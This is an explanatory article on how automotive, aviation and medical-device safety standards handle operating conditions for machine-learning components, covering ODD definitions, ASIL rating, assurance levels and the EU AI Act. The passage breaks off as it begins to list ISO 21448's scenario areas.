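# Operating-condition analysis in automotive, aviation and medical safety standards for machine learning

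## What operating conditions are and why learned components depend on them

Operating-condition analysis is the part of safety engineering in which developers list the circumstances in which a system has to work and look for those that could make it dangerous. An operating condition is any circumstance of use that can affect how the system behaves, such as rain, a particular stretch of road, dense traffic, a patient's age, an inexperienced user, an older scanner or the order in which ward staff do their work. Road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices each have their own safety documents, many of which do not directly consider machine learning. Yet a growing number of these systems contain a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the input and output processing it needs to run.

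Developers of a safety-critical system often assemble a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their safeguards are enough. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, the argument works only if the developers have defined the operating environment, because it applies only to environments similar to those they considered during design.

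### Harm, risk and failure

The International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs. A system is considered safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. The National Academies point out that this level depends on context, so the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military use.

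The probability of harm depends partly on exposure, which is how often a condition occurs or what share of operating time it takes up. A camera system that fails to detect pedestrians in fog poses a greater risk on a foggy coast than in a desert.

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part can no longer function as intended. Many of the problems that operating conditions cause involve no failure in this narrow sense. Suppose low sun shines into a car's camera and the software overlooks a pedestrian, even though the lens is clean, the wiring is sound and the code runs as its developers built it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, addresses hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. The definitions that the glossary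 page *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces from it restrict "hazard" to that cause and "harm" to people. A separate car standard, ISO 21448, deals with systems in which nothing has broken. In its terms, the low sun is a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the hazardous reaction.

Developers give each part of a system an assurance level, a grade that depends on the severity of the possible harm and determines how strict the development process must be. Cars have the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), aviation has the development assurance level (DAL), and medical devices have software safety classes. The letter grades can confuse people who move between sectors, because ISO 26262 runs from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent, while aviation uses A for its most stringent grade.

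### Laws, standards and guidance

The documents that call for this analysis differ in legal force. In European aviation, the European Commission adopts implementing rules as regulations, which EASA's *FAQ n.19117* describes as binding in their entirety and directly applicable in the member states. Acceptable means of compliance and certification specifications rank below these rules, and EASA classes both as non-binding. An applicant may use an alternative to an acceptable means of compliance if there is evidence that the alternative meets the intent of the rule.

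A standard is a document that experts have agreed on through a standards body. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company must meet every requirement to claim compliance, even if it follows the standard voluntarily.

ISO publishes a technical specification when the subject is still developing or when experts cannot yet agree on a full standard. It publishes a publicly available specification (PAS) to meet an urgent need. A PAS lasts at most six years, after which ISO converts or withdraws it. Guidance explains or recommends but creates no requirement of its own. One example is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which EASA presents as a first set of usable objectives, neither definitive nor detailed. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy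 AI in response to the European Union's AI Act.

### How a component learns, and what its accuracy means

EASA's concept paper treats supervised learning most fully. In this method, developers collect examples that each pair an input with the right answer, called a label, such as a street photograph with the label "pedestrian". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labels. A neural network for vision can have millions or billions of these parameters. The trained model is a mathematical function that turns any member of the input space (the set of inputs the component may receive) into an output. Developers test it by counting its errors on labelled examples that they kept out of training.

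That count describes the test examples, and it carries over to new inputs only if they are like those examples. EASA includes this limitation in its definition of generalisation as the ability to perform well on unseen data, where "unseen" data still come from the same distribution as the training data. Statistical theory offers guarantees about errors on new inputs, but the National Academies note that these guarantees rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

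A little arithmetic shows how much a single accuracy figure can hide. The overall error rate is a weighted sum,

E = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …,

where each s is the share of inputs that arrive under some condition and each e is the error rate under that condition. Take an invented detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary weather and 10% in heavy rain at night, and suppose that 2% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in such rain. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.3%. That looks respectable, although two thirds of the misses come from one fiftieth of the cases. Now sell the same car in a region where the share is 20%. The miss rate rises to about 2.1%, seven times as high, and nobody has touched the software.

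This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a component and the data it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to several causes. A change in the mix of cases, as in the invented example, reduces accuracy because training tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The committee says this happens frequently with medical imaging systems, which developers train on data from a university hospital and then install in hospitals with very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Shift also arises when the training data include few or no examples of some intended conditions. A model trained on clear pictures of stop signs will have difficulty recognizing them in harsh conditions. Developers who cannot safely collect data on rare, dangerous situations often simulate them, so the component first encounters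 real ones on the road.

Even without any shift, learned components have high error rates by the standards of safety engineering. The National Academies compare the 5% error that researchers regard as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can reach. The comparison is loose because mislabeled pictures and subsystem failures are different quantities, but no plausible conversion closes a gap that large. The committee concludes that statistical learning alone cannot close it either. The rest of the system therefore has to allow for the component's errors, which makes it important to know when they occur.

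### Why an omitted condition leaves no visible gap

In conventional development, an engineer who wants a car to cope with heavy rain writes a requirement, such as that the car must slow down above a certain rainfall. A programmer writes code for it, a tester writes a test, and both link their work to the requirement. A reviewer can then use the links to find requirements that have no code, as well as code that isn't linked to any requirement.

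A learned component's specification, in the National Academies' account, is its set of training examples. The component contains no list of operating conditions, so heavy rain enters the design only through training pictures that show it. If developers leave those pictures out, the network still has the same layers and number of parameters, and training still finishes normally. The test score may even rise if the test set also lacks the hard cases. When the network later receives a rainy picture, it still returns an answer.

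The National Academies consider it impossible to find gaps in coverage by inspecting a large model's internals, and difficult to tell with existing methods whether a new input is well covered. Coverage is hard to define for camera images, because every picture is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Many projects also use data collected for another purpose, with no stated boundaries to compare against.

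During training, a model can also learn to rely on conditions that its developers did not intend it to use. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background, a condition of the photography, as evidence for bears.

Engineers forget conditions in ordinary software too, and tracing cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. But when a condition has been written down, they can find out whether the code omits it by tracing the requirement to the code. With a learned component, the team has to compare the written conditions with the data, and then measure performance under each condition, before it can know whether the product accounts for it.

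In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue that established aviation development standards are inadequate because of this move from requirements to data. EASA keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and proposes new methods for the layers that rely on learning. It also treats a correct and complete definition of the component's operating conditions as a prerequisite for adequate datasets. But nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, as the National Academies observe, so safety also depends on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly between the examples it was given. Listing the conditions helps a team decide which examples to collect, but it cannot show that the assumption holds.

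### Three examples

A camera-based road-object detector takes images from a car and returns the position and type of each object, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or lorry. The dangerous errors are missed objects and wrong labels. Rain, fog, snow, smoke, dust and low light all degrade the image. Distant objects are ambiguous even in good weather, and parked vehicles hide people. Even on roads that its designers described well, a car will eventually meet something that was not in the training set, such as a new kind of vehicle.

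A runway-locating vision system uses images from an aircraft's camera to estimate where the runway is during the approach. A wrong estimate could guide the aircraft towards the wrong line or touchdown point. EASA includes a visual landing guidance system among its use cases. Haze, glare from a low sun, snow on the runway and worn markings could all cause errors. An unusually steep approach could too, because it changes the runway's shape in the image, as could a nearby road or taxiway that resembles a runway from the air.

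A hospital sepsis alert reads the electronic patient record and warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It can cause harm by missing cases or by sounding so often that nurses stop responding. As in medical imaging, performance depends on the patient mix, and a model trained on adults at one hospital may do badly with transplant patients at another. Performance also depends on workflow. Wards differ in how often nurses record blood pressure and how quickly the laboratory returns results, and a new record system may store the same measurement in different units. Doctors may order a blood test because they already suspect infection, so the presence of a result can itself be informative, but what it indicates changes when ordering habits change. Staff at the bedside cannot see these conditions directly, the way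 a driver can see fog.

### One abbreviation, two meanings

All three sectors have a term for the conditions in which a whole system is meant to work, but the terms are not exactly equivalent. The automotive term is operational design domain (ODD). *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from SAE J3016, the classification of driving automation by the engineering society SAE. Under that definition, an ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving automation system or one of its features, including weather, geography, time of day and the presence of certain traffic or road features.

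European aviation calls the corresponding concept the operational domain (OD), and EASA still used the term "declared operational domain" for an AI-based system in 2026. But EASA also uses "ODD" for the more detailed conditions that apply only to the learned component. It adapted that definition from SAE J3016, so the two read almost alike, even though SAE's covers a whole driving system and EASA's covers a part inside an aircraft system. Werner and colleagues warn about this conflicting usage. The National Academies also use the terms loosely, writing both "OD" and "ODD" in the same chapter for the domain of the whole system. Calling the car term the driving ODD and the aviation term the component ODD keeps the two apart.

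| Term in the sector's documents | Sector | What the conditions apply to | Unambiguous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Road vehicles | A whole driving automation system, or a feature of it | Driving ODD |
| OD | European aviation | The whole AI-based system | Operational domain |
| ODD | European aviation | The learned component alone | Component ODD |
| Intended use | Medical devices | The device, with its purpose, patients, users and setting | Intended use |

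A supplier asked for "the ODD" of a runway camera could reply with "daylight approaches in good visibility", which describes the aircraft system's operating conditions. But an aviation engineer would expect ranges for things like the angle of the sun to the lens and the width of the runway in the image.

Intended use is the loosest match of the four. It is the manufacturer's statement of what a device is for, and ISO 14971 lists its typical elements as the medical indication, patient population, part of the body, user profile, use environment and operating principle. Several of these are operating conditions in the full sense. For the sepsis alert, though, "use environment" covers how often nurses record blood pressure only if the manufacturer thinks to include it.

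## Which standards apply, and how far each covers machine learning

In all three sectors, a developer applies base standards to the whole product and supplements them with a newer document for the learned component. The base standards contain few or no requirements for training data, and several of the newer documents are still drafts.

Car makers use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and add ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Aircraft developers use ARP4754B for system development and ARP4761A for safety assessment, both from SAE, and DO-178C for software, from the US standards body RTCA. They can add EASA's concept paper and NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with EASA's first draft specifications on AI. SAE and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, are also writing a joint industry standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. Medical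 device makers use ISO 14971 for risk management, IEC 62304 for software and IEC 62366-1 for usability. ISO/TS 24971-2 explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning.

The table shows where each document stood in late 2026.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Scope | Main exclusions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cars** | | | | |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 (second edition) | Voluntary standard | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Hazards without a malfunction; training data |
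| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Voluntary standard | Hazards when nothing has broken, including foreseeable misuse | Malfunctions; machine learning appears only in an informative annex |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary specification, marked for revision | AI elements in series-production road vehicles | Mopeds; development of AI outside the vehicle; specific guidance on AI-based software tools |
| **Aviation** | | | | |
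| ARP4754B | 2023 | Recommended practice | Development of aircraft and systems | Objectives for learning from data |
| ARP4761A | 2023 | Recommended practice | Safety assessment | A method for calculating a learned component's reliability |
| DO-178C | 2011 | Accepted means of compliance | Airborne software | Behaviour that comes from data |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Non-binding guidance | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Reinforcement learning; symbolic AI; Level 3 |
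| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance | Adds all three of the topics missing from Issue 02 | Final text still to come |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal, no force yet | Supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Reinforcement learning; knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | None yet | Supervised learning, up to DAL C | Learning in service; security; human factors |
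| **Medical devices** | | | | |
| ISO 14971 | 2019 | Voluntary standard, recognised by regulators | Risk management for all devices | Guidance specific to machine learning |
| IEC 62304 | 2006, amended 2015 | Voluntary standard, recognised by regulators | Software life cycle | Training and datasets |
| IEC 62366-1 | 2015, amended 2020 | Voluntary standard, recognised by regulators | Usability and errors in use | Accuracy of the model itself |
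| ISO/TS 24971-2 | June 2026 | Guidance | Devices that use machine learning | Large language models; generative AI |

EASA's levels describe how the work divides between the AI and the person. In the scheme that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, a Level 1 system helps people gather information or make decisions, and a Level 2 system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. A Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention.

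The base standards are voluntary, but companies are under pressure to follow them. Car makers commonly write ISO 26262 into supplier contracts, and US and European aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way to show that software meets their rules. A company that departs from such a standard has to persuade its customer or regulator that its own method is as good.

### Why the base standards fit learned components badly

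Researchers first described the mismatch between safety standards and machine learning in cars. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki identified five areas of the standard's safety life cycle where machine learning causes problems: hazard identification, failure modes, training sets, how much a design relies on learning, and the software techniques the standard recommends. They argued that a training set is inherently an incomplete specification, whereas the standard expects developers to specify a function fully. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki assessed each requirement in the standard's software part, considering only supervised learning, and drafted new requirements where they found gaps.

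Aviation's equivalent is SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" from the committee now writing ED-324/ARP6983. It compares the existing software, hardware and system standards with a typical machine-learning project, then outlines what a new standard would need. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) does the same with a working example, ADIMA, which uses small neural networks to identify the LED connected to an aircraft's electronics from how its voltage changes with current. The same design could serve cabin lighting at DAL D, a low assurance level, or emergency lighting at DAL A, the highest.

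According to the analyses, the common cause is that a learned component breaks the links between requirements, code and tests on which conventional assurance depends. Under DO-178C, those links start with high-level requirements for the software, which a team refines into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. At DAL D, the standard may require assurance of only the high-level requirements. From DAL C upwards, it also covers the low-level ones.

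A runway-locating network can have a high-level requirement, such as a maximum error in the estimated position of the runway. Luettig and colleagues describe the data, training settings and performance measures as taking the place of low-level requirements. Engineers can trace the high-level requirement to a dataset and check that the dataset has the properties they asked for. A gap in traceability remains between the dataset and what the trained network does, because the training algorithm determines the network's behaviour without recording which picture produced which behaviour.

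Design review suffers for a related reason, which is that reviewers can't read a neural network's parameters the way they read code. When a line of code compares an altitude with a limit, a reviewer can ask where the limit came from and notice that someone has typed "greater than" instead of "less than". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation on the draft standard, says that people design conventional software for other people to understand and audit, while humans can't directly understand the design of a complex learned model.

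Structural coverage is the third method that does not carry over to machine learning. It measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, to expose missing tests, missing requirements and code that no requirement calls for. Statement coverage, the weakest form, requires the tests to execute every statement. The strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage, requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "warn if the gear is up and the aircraft is low", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two in which a different condition is false each time.

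A typical image-recognition network has almost no decisions of this kind. It performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single test image can execute every statement in the code. Coverage then reaches 100%, but the team has learned almost nothing about how the network performs in fog. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed lines, but Luettig and colleagues report that this does not cover behaviour in the same way.

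ADIMA shows what such a measure can miss. Its classifier correctly identified the colour of every LED in the training and validation data. When the researchers gave it data from motors and empty sockets, it was wrong every time and usually reported complete confidence. The code had no bug for a reviewer to find. The researchers added a second network to reject inputs unlike the training data. It rejected the motors and empty sockets but accepted a different type of green LED whose electrical behaviour resembled a blue one's.

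In a safety assessment under ARP4761A, engineers assign each failure condition a tolerable probability per flight hour and then calculate whether the design meets it. If a network recognises an object 98% of the time on test data, they cannot use that figure in the calculation, because the failures may cluster in one kind of weather. Luettig and colleagues consider how to calculate reliability for machine learning an open research question. Aircraft designers often combine two parts with lower assurance levels to achieve a higher one, which requires the parts to fail independently. Luettig and colleagues doubt whether engineers can show this for two redundant networks.

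Later documents have fixed part of this. ISO 21448 extended the car standards in 2022 to hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 added guidance on AI elements. EASA's concept paper and the draft ED-324/ARP6983 set objectives for data and training in place of low-level requirements. EASA's proposed Issue 03 extends to Level 3, which addresses a complaint from Luettig and colleagues that many objectives in Issue 02 assumed a human user and did not apply to ADIMA. There is still no agreed replacement for structural coverage as a measure of when a team has tested enough. Under the new documents, developers have to justify their datasets, but mostly have to work out for themselves how much data is sufficient.

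### Cars

A camera-based road-object detector needs all three car documents. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without one. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both kinds for the learned component, because it addresses output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements (ISO, 2024). It discusses machine learning in general but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which is a notable omission because modern detectors are deep neural networks.

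ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI systems within the vehicle. If a manufacturer monitors its fleet with a learned system in a data centre, the document covers that system's interaction with the car but leaves its development to other guidance. It also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so a team that labels its training images with an AI tool needs another source to justify using it. The scope statement mentions no maximum ASIL, so a developer may apply the document to a function rated ASIL D, the most demanding level, but this doesn't show that its methods are sufficient for such a function.

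The 2024 text is still current, but ISO (2024) changed its status to "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. By May, the catalogue listed two preliminary projects for a two-part successor, both marked as abandoned. The revision may still continue, because committees sometimes drop a preliminary project and restart the work under another number. Publicly available specifications have a six-year limit, so ISO has until the end of 2030 to convert or withdraw the 2024 text.

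### Aviation

SAE and EUROCAE have not yet published ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's public page, lists the document as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a meeting due on 7 December. The date could well slip again, since SAE's first ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments. The supporting information, the worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) are due in June 2027.

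Draft 7 of the standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, limits the first issue to supervised learning. Training must finish before the component enters service, which excludes systems that continue to learn in flight. The draft also excludes security and human factors, although EUROCAE plans a separate report on each. The committee warned that the content could change.

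The most consequential limit is that the standard covers learned components only up to DAL C, with equivalent limits for air traffic systems. Developers must first carry out a functional hazard assessment to determine the effects of each function failing. If a learned component needs a level above DAL C as a result, they cannot use the standard. DAL C corresponds to failures with major effects, one step below hazardous and two below catastrophic. A runway-locating system that gives the pilot a cross-check in clear daylight might qualify, but one that guides the aircraft to the ground in fog would almost certainly not, unless other equipment provided enough protection to lower the level required of the learned component.

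The committee defends the ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The ceiling also keeps some of the hardest questions about testing out of the standard, because DO-178C requires only statement coverage at DAL C, with stricter forms required at DAL B and DAL A.

EASA similarly anticipates limits on applications whose learned components contain items at DAL A or B in Issue 02 of its concept paper, even though it grades its objectives up to DAL A. Luettig and colleagues compared the grades and found no difference between A and B. The differences between B and C came mainly from requirements for independent checking, and even DAL D required most of the objectives. For now, the assurance level therefore affects whether a learned component is admissible more than how much work its developers must do.

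EASA is turning this guidance into rules in two steps. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis. The first step, NPA 2025-07, proposes general specifications for any field of aviation, and EASA took comments on it from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. The second step will write those specifications into the rules for individual fields. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that this proposal was still to come and that EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments on the first. EASA (2026) also collected comments on Issue 03 of the concept paper until 12 August.

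An applicant with a project under way therefore has guidance but no finished standard. The sensible course is to follow Issue 02, consult the draft ED-324/ARP6983 and agree the method with the authority before collecting expensive data. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has preferred to gain experience with individual applicants before writing guidelines. It supports a framework called Overarching Properties, in which the applicant argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the implementation matches it under foreseeable operating conditions, and that anything extra in the implementation is harmless. This lets applicants fit the method to the product, but they cannot be sure the authority will accept it.

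### Medical devices

A manufacturer of a hospital sepsis alert needs all three base standards. ISO 14971 covers the harm that could follow from a missed case, IEC 62304 covers the software development, and IEC 62366-1 covers the chance that a nurse misreads or ignores the alert. For the learned component, ISO/TS 24971-2 provides guidance for use alongside ISO 14971. It adds no requirements to that standard, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), from the testing and certification organisation NSF. The guidance grew out of AAMI TIR 34971, a 2023 report from a US medical device association. NSF considers its most practical part to be a table that links hazards such as poor data quality, bias and excessive trust to the harm they could cause and to possible controls.

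The guidance mostly identifies problems without quantifying them. It mentions sample sizes for patient groups, label reliability and thresholds for detecting drift, but NSF found that it develops none of them. A manufacturer deciding how many transplant patients to include in the test set will have to rely on statistics and clinical evidence.

ISO (2026) excludes devices that employ large language models or generative AI. NSF objects that the boundary is unclear, and that the exclusion is self-contradictory on a strict reading because these models meet the document's own definition of machine learning. The charge of contradiction is overstated, since a document may cover a class of products and exclude some of its members. The unclear boundary is the stronger objection. A sepsis alert that calculates a score from blood pressure and laboratory results is plainly within scope. If the manufacturer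 adds a language model that reads the nurses' notes and returns only "infection suspected" or "not suspected", the device now employs a large language model, yet its output is as narrow and testable as that of any other classifier. NSF lists several such hybrids, including image-cleaning software built on generative networks, and expects manufacturers to decide for themselves where the boundary lies and justify the decision in their risk files.

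ISO's scope statement sets no upper limit on software safety class. Medical guidance therefore restricts the type of model and leaves the severity of harm to the ordinary risk process, while the aviation draft restricts both model type and severity.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only instrument here that is itself law, and it applies to the three sectors by two routes. Its requirements for high-risk systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The data requirement bears directly on operating conditions, since training and test data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work.

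The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these requirements directly to medical devices. A device is high-risk if the device rules require an independent body to assess it and AI is either a safety component or the device itself. Most diagnostic software is high-risk, and a sepsis alert very probably would be too. The manufacturer has to satisfy both the AI Act and the medical device rules, but can combine the paperwork. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to the indirect route.

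The AI Act already leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own sector laws. Most of its provisions do not apply to them directly. Instead, it amends the vehicle and aviation laws so that legislators must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write new sector rules. Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. A supplier of a runway camera will therefore meet the Act's requirements through aviation rules, once those exist, and a supplier of a road-object detector will do so through vehicle type approval.

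The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was originally due to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of a package to simplify the rules. The Council gave the package its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) notes that some new provisions apply from 2 December 2026. Device manufacturers can plan for August 2028, but should confirm the date in the amended Article 113, which sets when the Act's provisions apply. For cars and aircraft, the relevant dates will be those in future rules for each sector.

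## Defining the driving domain and finding triggering conditions for road vehicles

Carmakers analyze operating conditions for three purposes. Under ISO 26262, they look for driving situations in which a fault could hurt someone. They also define the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which a feature may run. Under ISO 21448, they look for conditions that can keep a feature from working properly even when none of its parts is faulty. The same condition, such as rain, can appear in all three analyses for different reasons.

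### Rating a malfunction under ISO 26262

Engineers first list the ways the whole vehicle could malfunction, such as steering without a command or failing to brake. They then list operational situations. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) describes these as high-level scenarios in a vehicle's life, such as driving at high speed or parking on a slope. A malfunction combined with a situation is a hazardous event, and engineers rate each event separately. The industry has no standard way to choose the situations, although SAE publishes example variables in its recommended practice J2980.

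Each event needs three ratings. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out the classes:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It describes the driving situation and has nothing to do with how often the electronics fail.
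- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table in the standard converts the three classes into an ASIL. It has 36 cells for classes above zero, but simple addition reproduces all of them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough. For the worst injuries, S3, the results are:

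| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | B | C | D |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

Suppose a car drives itself through a town, and a processor fault deletes every pedestrian from the road-object detector's output. The car could kill someone, so severity is S3. Pedestrians are close to the road on almost every town trip, so exposure is E4. The person in the driver's seat is reading and has no chance to brake, so controllability is C3. These three numbers add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

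Now suppose the manufacturer limits the feature to motorways, where people on the carriageway are rare. If the team rates that situation E2, the total falls to 8 and the event rates ASIL B. The fault, the severity of the injury and the ability of the person in the driver's seat to prevent it are unchanged. The lower rating depends entirely on the claim that people are rarely on foot on motorways, so a reviewer should ask for the records of breakdowns and accidents used to support it.

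The exposure rating also depends on how finely the team divides the situations. Driving on a motorway is common, but driving on a wet motorway at dusk past a broken-down lorry is rare. A team that rated many such narrow situations separately could give each a low ASIL, even if the fault were equally dangerous in all of them. The team has to add the exposures together before anybody relies on the result.

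The team derives a safety goal from each hazard. A safety goal is a top-level requirement, such as "prevent lane departures while the system is engaged". It has the same ASIL as its hazard, or the highest ASIL among its hazards if it covers several. Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to raise the ASILs of some systems because drivers will be less able to intervene.

### Writing down the driving ODD

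To study a detector that works as built, the team first has to say where and when the car is supposed to drive itself.

Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), published by BSI as PAS 1883, sets out a common vocabulary for defining the driving domain. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), has the same three-part structure and adds rules for writing the definition. Both mainly concern Levels 3 and 4 on SAE's scale for cars, which is unrelated to EASA's levels for aviation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no driver to take over within its driving ODD.

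The taxonomy has three top-level parts:

- Scenery is everything with a fixed location, including roads, junctions, tunnels, signs and the road surface. A bridge that opens for ships still counts, because its location doesn't change.
- Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and radio connections.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself, including its speed.

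Much of the taxonomy's usefulness comes from its numbers. On Khastgir's scale, light rain is below 2.5 mm per hour, heavy rain is between 7.6 and 50 mm, and a cloudburst is above 100 mm. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night means less than 1 lux. A rainfall limit must also include the time and area over which it is averaged, because the rain falling on one car at one moment can be much heavier than the average. Fog is harder to express. Visibility describes what people can see, so it transfers directly only to sensors that use visible light, such as cameras, and is of little use for radar.

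A vague entry is risky because, under ISO's rules, a developer who chooses a broad category accepts everything listed beneath it, so "rainfall" with no limit includes cloudbursts. Entries can also depend on each other. One of ISO's examples is a system that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir points out that written statements can capture such links, while a checklist of permitted conditions may not.

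Here is an invented sample for a motorway feature that uses the road-object detector. "Optical range" is short for meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength.

| Attribute | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Road type | Include motorways with a central barrier; exclude tunnels, toll plazas and road works |
| Lanes | Include roads with at least two lanes in each direction and clear, permanent markings |
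| Rain and snow | Include rain up to 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute at a rain gauge; exclude snowfall |
| Fog, smoke and dust | Include an optical range of at least 500 m |
| Light | Include daylight above 2,000 lux; exclude a sun ahead of the car and less than 10° above the horizon |
| Road users | Include cars, lorries, buses and motorcycles, moving or stationary |
| Speed | Up to 110 km/h when dry; up to 80 km/h in any rain |

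The sample ODD excludes pedestrians because they are not allowed on motorways, but a driver whose car has broken down may get out and walk along the carriageway. ISO therefore distinguishes the driving ODD from the target operational domain, meaning the real-world conditions where the car will operate, and accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that happens there. The developer needs other safety measures, including a fallback manoeuvre, for conditions outside the ODD. The detector still has to be trained on pedestrians, even though the ODD excludes them.

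The rain limit has a different weakness. Few cars carry a rain gauge, but ISO requires developers to define each attribute so that the system can tell whether it is still inside the limit. A team would have to replace the sample's figure with something the car can measure, or show how the car's sensor readings relate to it. Even published examples define rainfall loosely. Khastgir reproduces a definition from the Capri project, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, which permits rainfall of "up to 10 mm/h" without giving the time or area that PAS 1883 requires.

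The definition also determines which tests the team has to run. ISO expects tests inside the driving ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should refuse to engage. The definition and these tests apply to the whole car. Ranges for the detector's own inputs, such as the size of a pedestrian in pixels, belong to a separate step in ISO/PAS 8800.

### What ISO 21448 adds

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise from two kinds of functional insufficiency. The specification may be inadequate, for instance because it does not define what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. Or the system may perform too poorly, for instance when its detector misses a pedestrian against a low sun.

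An insufficiency can stay hidden for years until a triggering condition exposes it. Even then, harm occurs only if someone is in the way. Low sun on an empty road may make the detector fail without hurting anyone, and the developers may never learn of the failure.

The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver stops paying attention to a Level 2 system or believes the system is on when it is off. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. According to the experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed, this exclusion applies to hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. That is debatable, because a trick that many drivers know about is easy to foresee.

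The team can reuse the vehicle-level hazards from ISO 26262 but doesn't assign an ASIL. According to Becker and colleagues, a hazardous event needs further analysis if it could injure someone and isn't easy to control, meaning that both severity and controllability are above zero. The team doesn't consider exposure at this stage, so it cannot drop an event just because it is rare. Later steps set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.

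ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas:

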